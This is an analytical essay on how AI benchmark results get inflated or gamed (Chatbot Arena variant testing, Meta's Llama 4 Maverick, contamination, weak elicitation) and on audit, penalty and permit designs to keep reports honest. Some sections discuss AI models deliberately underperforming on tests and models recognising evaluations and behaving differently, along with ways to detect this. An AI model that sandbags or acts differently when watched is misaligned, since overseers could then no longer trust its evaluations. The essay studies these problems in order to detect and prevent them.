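Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models run by the organisation LMArena. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated *d* points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

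Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many unnamed variants and published only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate ranking for tasks with images. Google tested ten between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same site.

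*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates of how much testing several variants raises the best rating. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten simulated variants, and another reports a gain of about 50 from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers themselves chose the spread between the simulated variants, and estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

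A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if chance is the only source of the spread. When two equal models are compared 3,000 times, chance moves the winning share by about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. The best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14 points. The simulated gains require spreads of 27 and 65 points, which are plausible only if voters like some variants more than others. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how different a developer's variants are.

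Singh and colleagues also tested the practice on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that this gap is ordinary noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. But a developer that publishes only the higher rating still benefits from the noise. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model were rated 1059 and 1097. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, although one pair is not enough to show how much variants usually differ.

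LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its rules have been public since March 2024. It also says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that new votes soon remove the effect of chance. After the criticism, it planned to mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. If the old votes stay in the rating, an 11-point error based on 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 more.

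New votes do not help if a developer has fitted its model to the voters' taste. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving much on others, as happened with pupils in Kentucky and Texas whose teachers prepared them for the state test.

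### Llama 4 and the unreleased version

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for the mid-sized model, Maverick, which was enough for second place. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which the public could not download.

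LMArena responded, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and promised to test the public version. That version came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Picking the luckiest of 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, would add only about 13 points to the score, so luck probably explains much less of the fall than the special tuning does.

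A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He blamed their uneven quality on software that still needed adjusting.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, also reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

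Publishing only the score of the best of several variants exaggerates how good a model is, but users can at least get that variant. Maverick's rating, however, came from a version they could not get. A penalty for false reports might not have applied, because Meta had disclosed the substitution, though inconspicuously. A rule tying each score to one identifiable version of a model would address the problem directly.

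### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in that text. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out. If a model can solve 60% of questions by itself, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test, its score is

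20% + 80% × 60% = 68%.

The same leak adds only 2 points to the score of a model that can already solve 90% of the questions, so contamination can also make a weak model look closer to a strong one.

Scores can be distorted without anyone intending it, because test questions can end up in a model's training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found over 45% overlap between training data and some question-answering benchmarks, and a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, could supply hidden answers from a well-known benchmark in 57% of cases. Overlap does not prove that a score is too high, because the model may not remember what it has seen or may have been able to answer anyway. A search for exact copies will also miss paraphrased questions.

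Training examples that closely resemble the test can have a similar effect. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that developers tailor their training in this way to SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Such tailoring is hard to distinguish from legitimate practice, because training a model on many programming problems may teach it to program. Only testing the model on different problems can show how far the skill extends.

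Branford and Kraft also criticise the arrangements behind FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark, and the two had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 was announced. OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. These facts don't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers could not know that the score's reliability depended on it.

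Contamination can damage a ranking even when few questions leak. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a question separates the best models from one another:

separating power = *φ*(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure).

*φ* is largest when a question's difficulty matches the models' ability. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for a fully leaked one. Suppose every leading model solves the same 80 of 100 questions, and another ten have leaked. The ranking then depends on the last ten, so one or two lucky answers can decide first place.

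### Favourable settings and missing results

The evaluator also affects the score by deciding how long the model may work, which tools it can use, how to word the instructions and how many attempts to allow. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent, it solves about 92% of them when any success in five attempts counts. Both figures are accurate, but a chart that compares the 92% with a rival's result from single attempts is misleading.

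Few developers test rival models themselves when they compare scores. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. The developer had rerun the rival models under one set-up in only eight cases. Only four reports stated that the developer had done more than one training run, so readers of the other 36 have little basis for judging how much a score might vary by luck. Türkoğlu used AI models to extract this information, so a few of the classifications may be wrong, although a program checked that the models' quotations appeared in the reports.

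A developer can also leave out the benchmarks on which its model did badly. Suppose its model is exactly as good as a rival's, and it compares the two on 20 benchmarks where chance produces score differences with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it publishes only the ten most favourable comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 1.5 points on average. When employers in New York withheld bias audits, outsiders could at least count those that had published nothing, but a developer that publishes ten good results gives no sign that it left out another ten.

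Benchmark makers can introduce a similar distortion when they choose the questions. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose organisers kept only questions that a selected group of existing models had failed. Suppose models A and B each solve half of all possible questions, and A's failing a question makes B no more or less likely to solve it. On a test made only of questions that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 50%. The organisers may have wanted only a hard test, but a reader who compares an old model with a new one will overestimate the progress between them.

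### Weak tests of dangerous abilities

A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards or a delayed launch can lower its model's score on a dangerous ability through weak elicitation, for instance by allowing the model only one attempt or counting a refusal to answer as a lack of knowledge.

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of computer system in 5% of its attempts. With one attempt per system, it scores 5%. With 50 independent attempts per system, it would get into about 92% of them. The second figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying, because one success may be enough. A developer whose policy requires safeguards for models that score above 20% could truthfully report 5% and launch without them.

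Weak elicitation is sometimes unintentional, since strong elicitation takes computing power and skilled staff time, and a team with a deadline may stop early. A regulator could check for a double standard by comparing the effort behind a developer's advertised scores with the effort behind its safety tests. If the developer allowed 50 attempts and every available tool on a programming benchmark, but only one attempt without tools on a hacking test, lack of money would not be a convincing explanation for the difference.

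There is little public evidence on how often developers do this. To measure it, someone would have to know how the developers ran their tests, repeat those tests with greater effort, and see how far the scores rose.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Published results usually omit basic settings that an outsider would need to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one of these settings. On benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, every result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work.

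Developers disclosed less than outsiders did. In 180 cases, the developer and an outsider had both published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers disclosed none.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, which shows how rarely anyone repeats another party's test. The one reporting party was often not the developer, because much of the collection comes from independent rankings. Only the developer had reported results for 15.1% of the pairs for agent benchmarks and 0.8% of the pairs for safety benchmarks.

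Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported a score by the same measure. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. But only 7.2% of all the pairs with more than one reporting party showed a difference that large. The higher figure comes from a small and probably unusual set of results, since people may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the first score, so it does not show that half of the unchecked scores are also wrong.

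#### How much of the disagreement is honest?

The 5% threshold does not account for scores that differ by chance. Suppose a model always gives the same answers to four fifths of a benchmark's questions and has an even chance of getting each of the others right. Two honestly reported runs would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 2% of the time on a benchmark with 200 questions, and 39% of the time on one with 30. An auditor should therefore adjust the threshold to the number of questions.

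Some scores differ because the evaluators used different instructions, time limits or tools. Because so many of these settings were not reported, Reuel and colleagues could not tell how many of the 94 disagreements came from chance, differences in method or gaming, and nobody else can tell from the published scores.

If the developer's and outsider's scores differ only by chance, the developer's should be higher about as often as it is lower, but if rivalry is distorting the results, it should usually be higher. A consistent lead would not prove gaming, because developers know their own models best and may honestly get better results from them. The next step would be to repeat the test with the developer's exact settings. If the outsider then gets the same score, the original gap came from the method. If a large gap remains, the developer may have tested a different version of the model,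 chosen its luckiest run or made a mistake.

### What an independent rerun can detect

LMArena's test of the public version of Maverick was an independent rerun. Meta had already disclosed the substitution in its fine print, but the rerun showed how much difference it made. A rerun can also remove most of the inflation from choosing the best of several variants, because the luck that helped the winner the first time is unlikely to recur.

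A rerun cannot detect contamination if it uses the same questions, since the model will recall the same answers. It also cannot correct a dangerous-ability score that is too low if the outside evaluator copies the developer's weak elicitation. To find an ability the developer missed, the evaluator has to try harder than the developer did, and even then a low score shows only that the ability did not appear with that much effort.

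To check a score, an evaluator also needs access to the model that produced it. Outsiders can rerun a test on a model they can download, but if a company offers its model only over the internet, it can change the model between the original test and the rerun. Before a model is released, outsiders can test it only if the developer permits it or a regulator has the power to demand access.

### Fresh and private questions

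Evaluators can check for contamination by also testing a model on new questions that measure the same ability. Contamination should not affect the score on these questions if they are really new. The new questions may be harder, so evaluators have to compare the model's change in score with that of similar models, as with the school tests. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while similar models without contamination fall by 4 points on average. Harder questions would explain about 4 of the suspect model's 10 lost points, and the other 6 would need another explanation, such as contamination. If the similar models are contaminated too, 6 points underestimates the effect of contamination on the suspect model's score.

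Keeping the questions private protects them for longer, but Wohnig and colleagues warn that it makes outsiders dependent on whoever owns the test. Outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair, whether the marking is right or whether one developer saw the questions in advance. This last concern arose with FrontierMath, even though its questions were not public.

Private questions can also leak when they are used. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send it the questions, and the developer may be able to store them. Singh and colleagues note that such developers can collect every question that Chatbot Arena sends to their models. A contract for a private test can forbid this, but it is safest to assume that each question is useful only once for each developer.

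Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing part of the test in every round and publishing the replaced questions. The organisers would also publish a digital fingerprint of each question and answer beforehand. This would keep the question secret but let anyone confirm later that the organisers had not altered the question or answer. It would not show whether the question is a good one.

New questions are likely to become more expensive. Once models can answer any question an ordinary specialist can write, only a few leading experts can write questions that distinguish between the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster as its difficulty increases. They support this with data on experts' pay from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and would benefit from greater spending on them.

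### Scores below chance

On a test of 200 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. It would score 35 or less under 1% of the time, so a model that scores 35 has probably recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them.

Psychologists use the same reasoning to identify people who fake memory loss. A score far below chance is strong evidence of faking, but most people who fake do not score below chance. An AI model could avoid detection in the same way. A model that can answer 90% of the questions but deliberately answers only 60% correctly still scores far above the 25% expected from guessing.

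*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models score below chance when told to do badly. The study used three small models and 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics), so guessing would give 10%. The models' instructions were to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model.

The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none fell significantly below 10%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

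The third model, Llama-3-8B, did do worse. Its score in economics, for example, fell from 49.2% to 30.0%. But it favoured certain positions in the list rather than avoiding the correct answers, choosing option E for 32% of the questions and option F for 26%. Choosing by position without regard to content gives about the same accuracy as guessing. In physics, its accuracy even rose by 33 percentage points on questions where E was the correct answer.

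Cacioli also told the models to choose the option least likely to be correct. Qwen then scored between 2.4% and 12%, and Phi between 3% and 8.4%. These two models could therefore avoid correct answers, but they did not do so when given only a general instruction to underperform.

Cacioli suggests looking for sudden changes in which answer positions a model chooses. This would have exposed Llama-3-8B, but an evaluator would need an honest set of the model's answers for comparison, because some models favour certain positions even when trying to answer correctly. Phi, for example, chose the last option for 19% of the questions when it was trying. A larger model might also underperform more skilfully than these three, by avoiding correct answers or spreading its mistakes evenly. The study shows that a model can score above chance and still be underperforming, but not how often checking for below-chance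 scores would miss this in today's best models.

### Models that notice the test

An AI model may recognise a test without anyone having designed it to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to recognise an emissions test. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that such a model may then do worse on a test of its abilities or appear safer than it would in ordinary use. The resulting score would be wrong even if the developer reported it in good faith after careful elicitation.

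When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it disclosed that the evaluator Apollo Research had found that the model recognised tests at a higher rate than any other model Apollo had seen. According to Kahn, Meta's own investigation found initial evidence that this might affect the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Meta decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

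The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. It may therefore become harder to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it suspects it is being tested. To find out whether this suspicion changes the result, an evaluator can make the test more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. But the developer usually holds the records of ordinary use, so an outsider needs its cooperation to make that comparison.

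## Penalties and audits that keep reports informative

An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has a reason to be lenient. Factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a stronger reason, because the factories chose and paid them. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit with readings of their air and water pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test whether auditors would report more honestly under a different arrangement.

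### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, the regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the limits, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification, but hardly anyone checked the reports. In the simple model's terms, the outcome penalty was large and the expected false-report penalty was close to zero. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

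The experiment covered 473 plants. A randomly chosen half switched to a new arrangement for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

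Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old arrangement. Nobody used those readings to judge the auditors, so they served as a second measurement.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | about 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | about 67% |
| False compliance (the difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
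| Share of reported passes that were false | about 34% | about 8% |

Under the old arrangement, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The bunching therefore came mostly from invented figures rather than from plants that kept their pollution just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new arrangements at the same time. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new arrangement than at plants under the old one, so the change cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

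The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement than at the comparison plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the highest 1% of readings.

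The study had too few plants to test each part of the arrangement separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible at the same time. The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business, and without repeat readings a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

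### How many cases an audit needs

In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. When a company instead reports a rate, such as the share of decisions its software gets right, the auditor has to allow for chance. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports such a rate every six months for six years. The auditor checks some of the reports and flags one if it differs from the checked value by more than

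1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*),

where *m* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of cases behind it. This is the usual 95% margin of error, with no added tolerance.

Suppose the true rate is 45% and the company reports 50%. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the auditor flags the report. With 100 cases, the margin is 9.8 points, and the same report passes. A company with a poor result can therefore protect itself by reporting on fewer cases. In one simulation, the company cut its sample from 1,000 to 100 and added 5 points whenever its true rate was below 40%. No fixed schedule of checks caught the company. When the auditor also flagged every report based on fewer than 500 cases, the first check caught it.

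Rearranging the formula gives the sample needed to expose an exaggeration of size *d*:

*n* > 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*)/*d*².

For 5 points at a reported rate of 50%, the minimum is 385 cases. For 1 point it is about 9,600.

These minimums are too low in practice, because the simulated company adds exactly 5 points to the true rate, while a real company would add them to an estimate that already contains random error. With 385 cases and that added error, an auditor who knew the true rate would catch the exaggeration only about half the time. Catching it 90% of the time would take about 1,050 cases, or more if the auditor's own figure also comes from a sample.

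A minimum sample size can hurt honest companies too. A service with 300 users cannot report on 500 of them, though an auditor could let it combine data from several periods.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. An honest company has a 5% chance of being flagged at each check, and about a 19% chance of being flagged at least once in four checks. Raising the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.5 brings the four-check chance back to 5%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is then 3.9 points, still small enough to expose a 5-point exaggeration.

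### Private audit dates

Suppose the auditor checks four of the twelve reports. A company that knows which four will be checked can be honest in those and exaggerate in the other eight. Its chance of being caught is then zero, so no penalty for false reports, however large, would deter it. English hospitals had a similar opportunity when they knew the period in which the government would measure emergency waits.

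If the auditor draws the four dates at random and keeps them private, every report has a one-in-three chance of a check. With samples large enough to reveal the exaggeration, the chance of catching the company is

- 33% if it exaggerates once,
- 75% if it exaggerates three times, and
- 99.8% if it exaggerates eight times.

A penalty of three times the gain from exaggerating a report is now enough to make the exaggeration unprofitable, with no extra work for the auditor.

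In the simulations too, a company that knew the dates of the checks escaped every time, while one that had to guess them was caught in all 30 runs. Burnat and Davidson also tried a schedule that checks every later report once a large gap appears. Compared with regular checks, this halved the unchecked exaggeration by a company that always exaggerated, but it did not help against one that knew the basic dates and avoided exaggerating on them.

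All of these results come from simulations in which companies follow fixed scripts and have no profits to weigh. The results therefore show which tricks a schedule can expose, but not how often real companies would try them.

### Tests that an AI system cannot recognise

Hiding the test date from the company does not help if the AI system recognises the test. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes checking a random sample of the system's ordinary work instead. Before the work begins, the auditor chooses which cases to check and publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, like those proposed for private test questions. The auditor judges the chosen cases afterwards, when the system can no longer change its behaviour.

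In a worked example, the limit is a 5% failure rate and the system's true rate is 6%. If the system recognises every test case and fails 60% less often on those cases, it passes a separate test of 400 cases 74% of the time and the hidden check 0.2% of the time.

The method needs an independent judge and access to real work, which may include private conversations. It is also better at detecting everyday failures than dangerous abilities. Ordinary users may never ask a model to break into a power station, so a sample of their requests would provide little evidence of whether it could.

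### A penalty for misdeclared use

A company can also mislead a regulator about what its system is for. Suppose a system fails on 2% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and customers send equal numbers of each, so the true failure rate is 6%. If the company declares that 90% of requests will be easy, and the regulator tests that mixture, the expected failure rate in the test is 2.8% and the system will probably pass a 5% limit.

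deVadoss would let the regulator compare the declared mixture with the requests that actually arrive, and charge a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. The part of the expected penalty that depends on the declaration is

*λ* × (sum of the squared differences between declared and actual shares),

where *λ* sets how severe the penalty is. In the example the sum is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If approval is worth 1 and *λ* is 10, the false declaration costs 3.2, more than three times what approval is worth.

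In 500 simulated deployments with eight kinds of request, systems that exceeded the limit won approval 45.7% of the time when there was no penalty. This fell to 1.2% with *λ* at 5 and about 0.2% with *λ* at 10, the same as if every company had told the truth. About 12% of companies still misstated their declarations with *λ* at 10, but by too little to matter. Small lies remain tempting, as they do under a sloped fine, because a penalty that grows with the square of the misstatement is almost zero for a slight one.

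The proposal assumes that the regulator can see how products are actually used, for instance from the records of cloud providers and app stores, and knows roughly what approval is worth. It could also punish honest companies whose customers start using a product differently. If people began asking a homework assistant for medical advice, its maker would owe a penalty for a change it may not have foreseen.

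### Permits that only compliant providers want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* how a regulator could get companies with bad systems to choose to stay out of the market. Under their scheme, a company pays a fee for a permit, and the revenue the permit allows depends on how well the company's system does in testing.

Suppose the fee is 10 million dollars. A provider that passes the test may earn up to 100 million, and one that fails earns nothing. If a system that breaks the rules has a 10% chance of passing by luck, its provider expects to earn 10 million and gains nothing by applying. A provider whose system has a 60% chance of passing expects 60 million and applies. To keep bad systems out, the regulator needs

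fee ≥ chance that a bad system passes × maximum revenue.

If the permit allowed revenue of 1 billion dollars, the fee would have to rise to 100 million, or the chance of a lucky pass would have to fall to 1%.

In an experiment with pictures of birds, the fee was 15 and the maximum revenue was 250. An image classifier trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum. An ordinary classifier, which often used the background as a shortcut, earned less than the fee.

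Some rules cannot work this way. Suppose a system must be at least 80% accurate for both men and women. One model scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that switches between them at random scores 82.5% for each group and passes. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that a regulator can exclude every bad provider and keep every good one only if all mixtures of forbidden results are also forbidden and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. Checklists with several separate requirements usually allow some of these mixtures. A regulator could forbid them, but would then also exclude a single model that scores 82.5% for both groups. It could instead set a minimum for a weighted average of the scores, but then a high score for one group could make up for a low score for the other.

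The scheme assumes that providers know how good their systems are, care only about expected profit, and cannot influence the test. A small company with a good system might not risk 10 million dollars on a 60% chance. A large company might launch a bad system at a loss to win customers from a rival.

### Leniency for reporting one's own failures

Regulators often learn about a failure only from the organisation that had it, and a fine for the failure gives that organisation a reason to stay silent. Suppose a regulator fines a firm 100 for a failure and another 200 for hiding it, but discovers only 10% of hidden failures. Reporting the failure costs the firm 100, while hiding it costs 10% × 300 = 30 on average, so a firm that cares only about money will hide it.

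Firms will all report their failures if the regulator cuts the fine to 25 for those that come forward. For a firm that would otherwise have hidden its failure, the expected cost of failing drops only from 30 to 25, so little deterrence is lost. But for a firm that would have reported anyway, it drops from 100 to 25. Suppose 40% of firms would have reported anyway. Under the full fine, the regulator learned of 46% of failures, and a failure cost a firm 58 on average. With the reduced fine, the regulator learns of every failure, but each costs only 25, so firms have less reason to prevent failures. Full immunity would bring in the same reports but eliminate the fine's deterrent effect.

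The regulator could keep the full fine if it raised the extra penalty for hiding from 200 to 900. Leniency is therefore most useful where detection is poor and the law caps penalties.

Aviation offers leniency within strict limits. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no other recent violations on record. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that near misses often give early warning of later failures, and that people report them only if they are safe from retaliation. They also credit aviation's safety record to mandatory reports, advance approval of designs and, in some cases, criminal liability.

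Pilots have a strong reason to avoid crashes even without fines, because they are on the plane. An AI developer may bear little of the harm its model does to others, so removing fines could reduce a developer's caution more than a pilot's.

#### AI incident reports

A regulator could reduce fines for AI developers that promptly report the incidents they must now disclose under Californian and federal rules, but it cannot stop them from losing customers or being sued by other people. In the example above, if going public costs a developer 50 in lost sales and damages, hiding the incident at an expected cost of 30 would still be cheaper, even if the regulator waived the entire fine for developers that report.

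Confidential reports would reduce that cost but leave customers unaware of a danger. One compromise is to keep reports of near misses confidential and free of penalties, but require developers to warn and compensate those affected by actual harm. Leniency for an actual incident could depend on how quickly the developer reported it and whether the developer had ignored earlier warnings. This proposal is an inference from aviation and the arithmetic above, and no published study has tested it on AI developers.

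A regulator should also be wary of treating the number of reports as a measure of safety. A developer that reports twenty incidents may be looking harder than one that reports two. Even a real fall in failures can mislead. In one of deVadoss's simulations, the operator of a deteriorating system sometimes withdraws it and gives the work to a more reliable but costlier fallback. Failures fall from 100 to 84 in 2,000 tasks, but once the fallback's cost per task exceeds about 7% of the harm from one failure, the operator and its customers are worse off overall.

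### Who audits AI developers

Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models mostly work under confidential contracts with the developers. Developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to test the next model needs to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. Refusing payment does not solve the problem, because the developer can still withhold access.

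Their proposal would give auditors secure access to confidential information and have them examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. It defines four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that still rely heavily on what the company tells auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

The proposed safeguards resemble those in financial auditing. Auditors' pay would not depend on the result, lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and audit firms would avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Brundage and colleagues consider these safeguards insufficient while companies choose and pay their own auditors. They want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives such as payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, but they do not recommend one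 because there is little evidence. The Gujarat experiment, which provides some of the best available evidence, supports combining a central fund with random assignment and repeat checks, but does not show that a fund would work alone.

They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain work from it, but the conflicts of interest they describe are well known in other industries.

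California has adopted parts of this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems, according to a California Senate press release. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters summarises the bill as barring registered auditors from retaliating against employees who blow the whistle. If an auditor broke the rules, the state could remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

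These laws may make auditors more trustworthy, but under a voluntary framework, a developer that expects a bad assessment can decline to have one. If only confident developers take part, the published assessments will make the industry look better than it is, as may have happened with New York's bias audits.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a false report long before an auditor could find it. If ten people know and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 2.5%, the chance that anyone does falls to about 22%. The penalty needed for deterrence then rises from about 2.5 times the gain from the false report to about 4.5 times.

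SB 53 protects some safety staff at AI developers who disclose certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to act. This list of recipients does not include private evaluators, who may be better able to understand a technical warning.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why this could matter. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals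 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these accounts. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them while raising a valid concern. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed may avoid all of them. A written agreement between developer and evaluator could state what staff may discuss and give them a protected channel for raising anything else.

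### Cost, secrecy and the auditors' own interests

Better audits cost more. The fee in Gujarat was almost twice what plants had been paying, though much of the increase paid for measurements that auditors should have been taking already. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might give up on a product rather than undergo even a basic audit. They also estimate that the specialised organisations that evaluate the most advanced models employ only a few hundred people full-time, and a sudden requirement for thorough audits could lead to many hasty ones. With so few qualified auditors, random assignment would often mean picking from two or three firms that all know the developer well.

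Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or make it easier to steal a model. Auditors can inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and publish only a summary, but readers then have to trust the summary. Keeping test questions and audit dates secret makes an audit harder to game. Hiding the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the limits on access has no such benefit, and makes the result harder to judge.

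Auditors who no longer depend on developers will still have their own interests. An auditor who could face a ruinous lawsuit may refuse to examine the riskiest models. Legal protection could prevent that, but if it is too broad, nobody may be liable when a model causes harm. An auditor punished only for missing dangers has a reason to fail safe models, just as one chosen by the developer has a reason to pass unsafe ones.

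To discourage both overestimates and underestimates, a regulator could ask auditors to predict a system's failure rate, then reduce their pay by the square of the difference between that prediction and the rate a hidden check later finds. An auditor then does best by giving an honest estimate. This works for common failures such as wrong answers or faulty code. A catastrophe that has never happened gives the regulator no later failure rate to compare with the prediction, so the regulator can only ask a second auditor to examine the same evidence.
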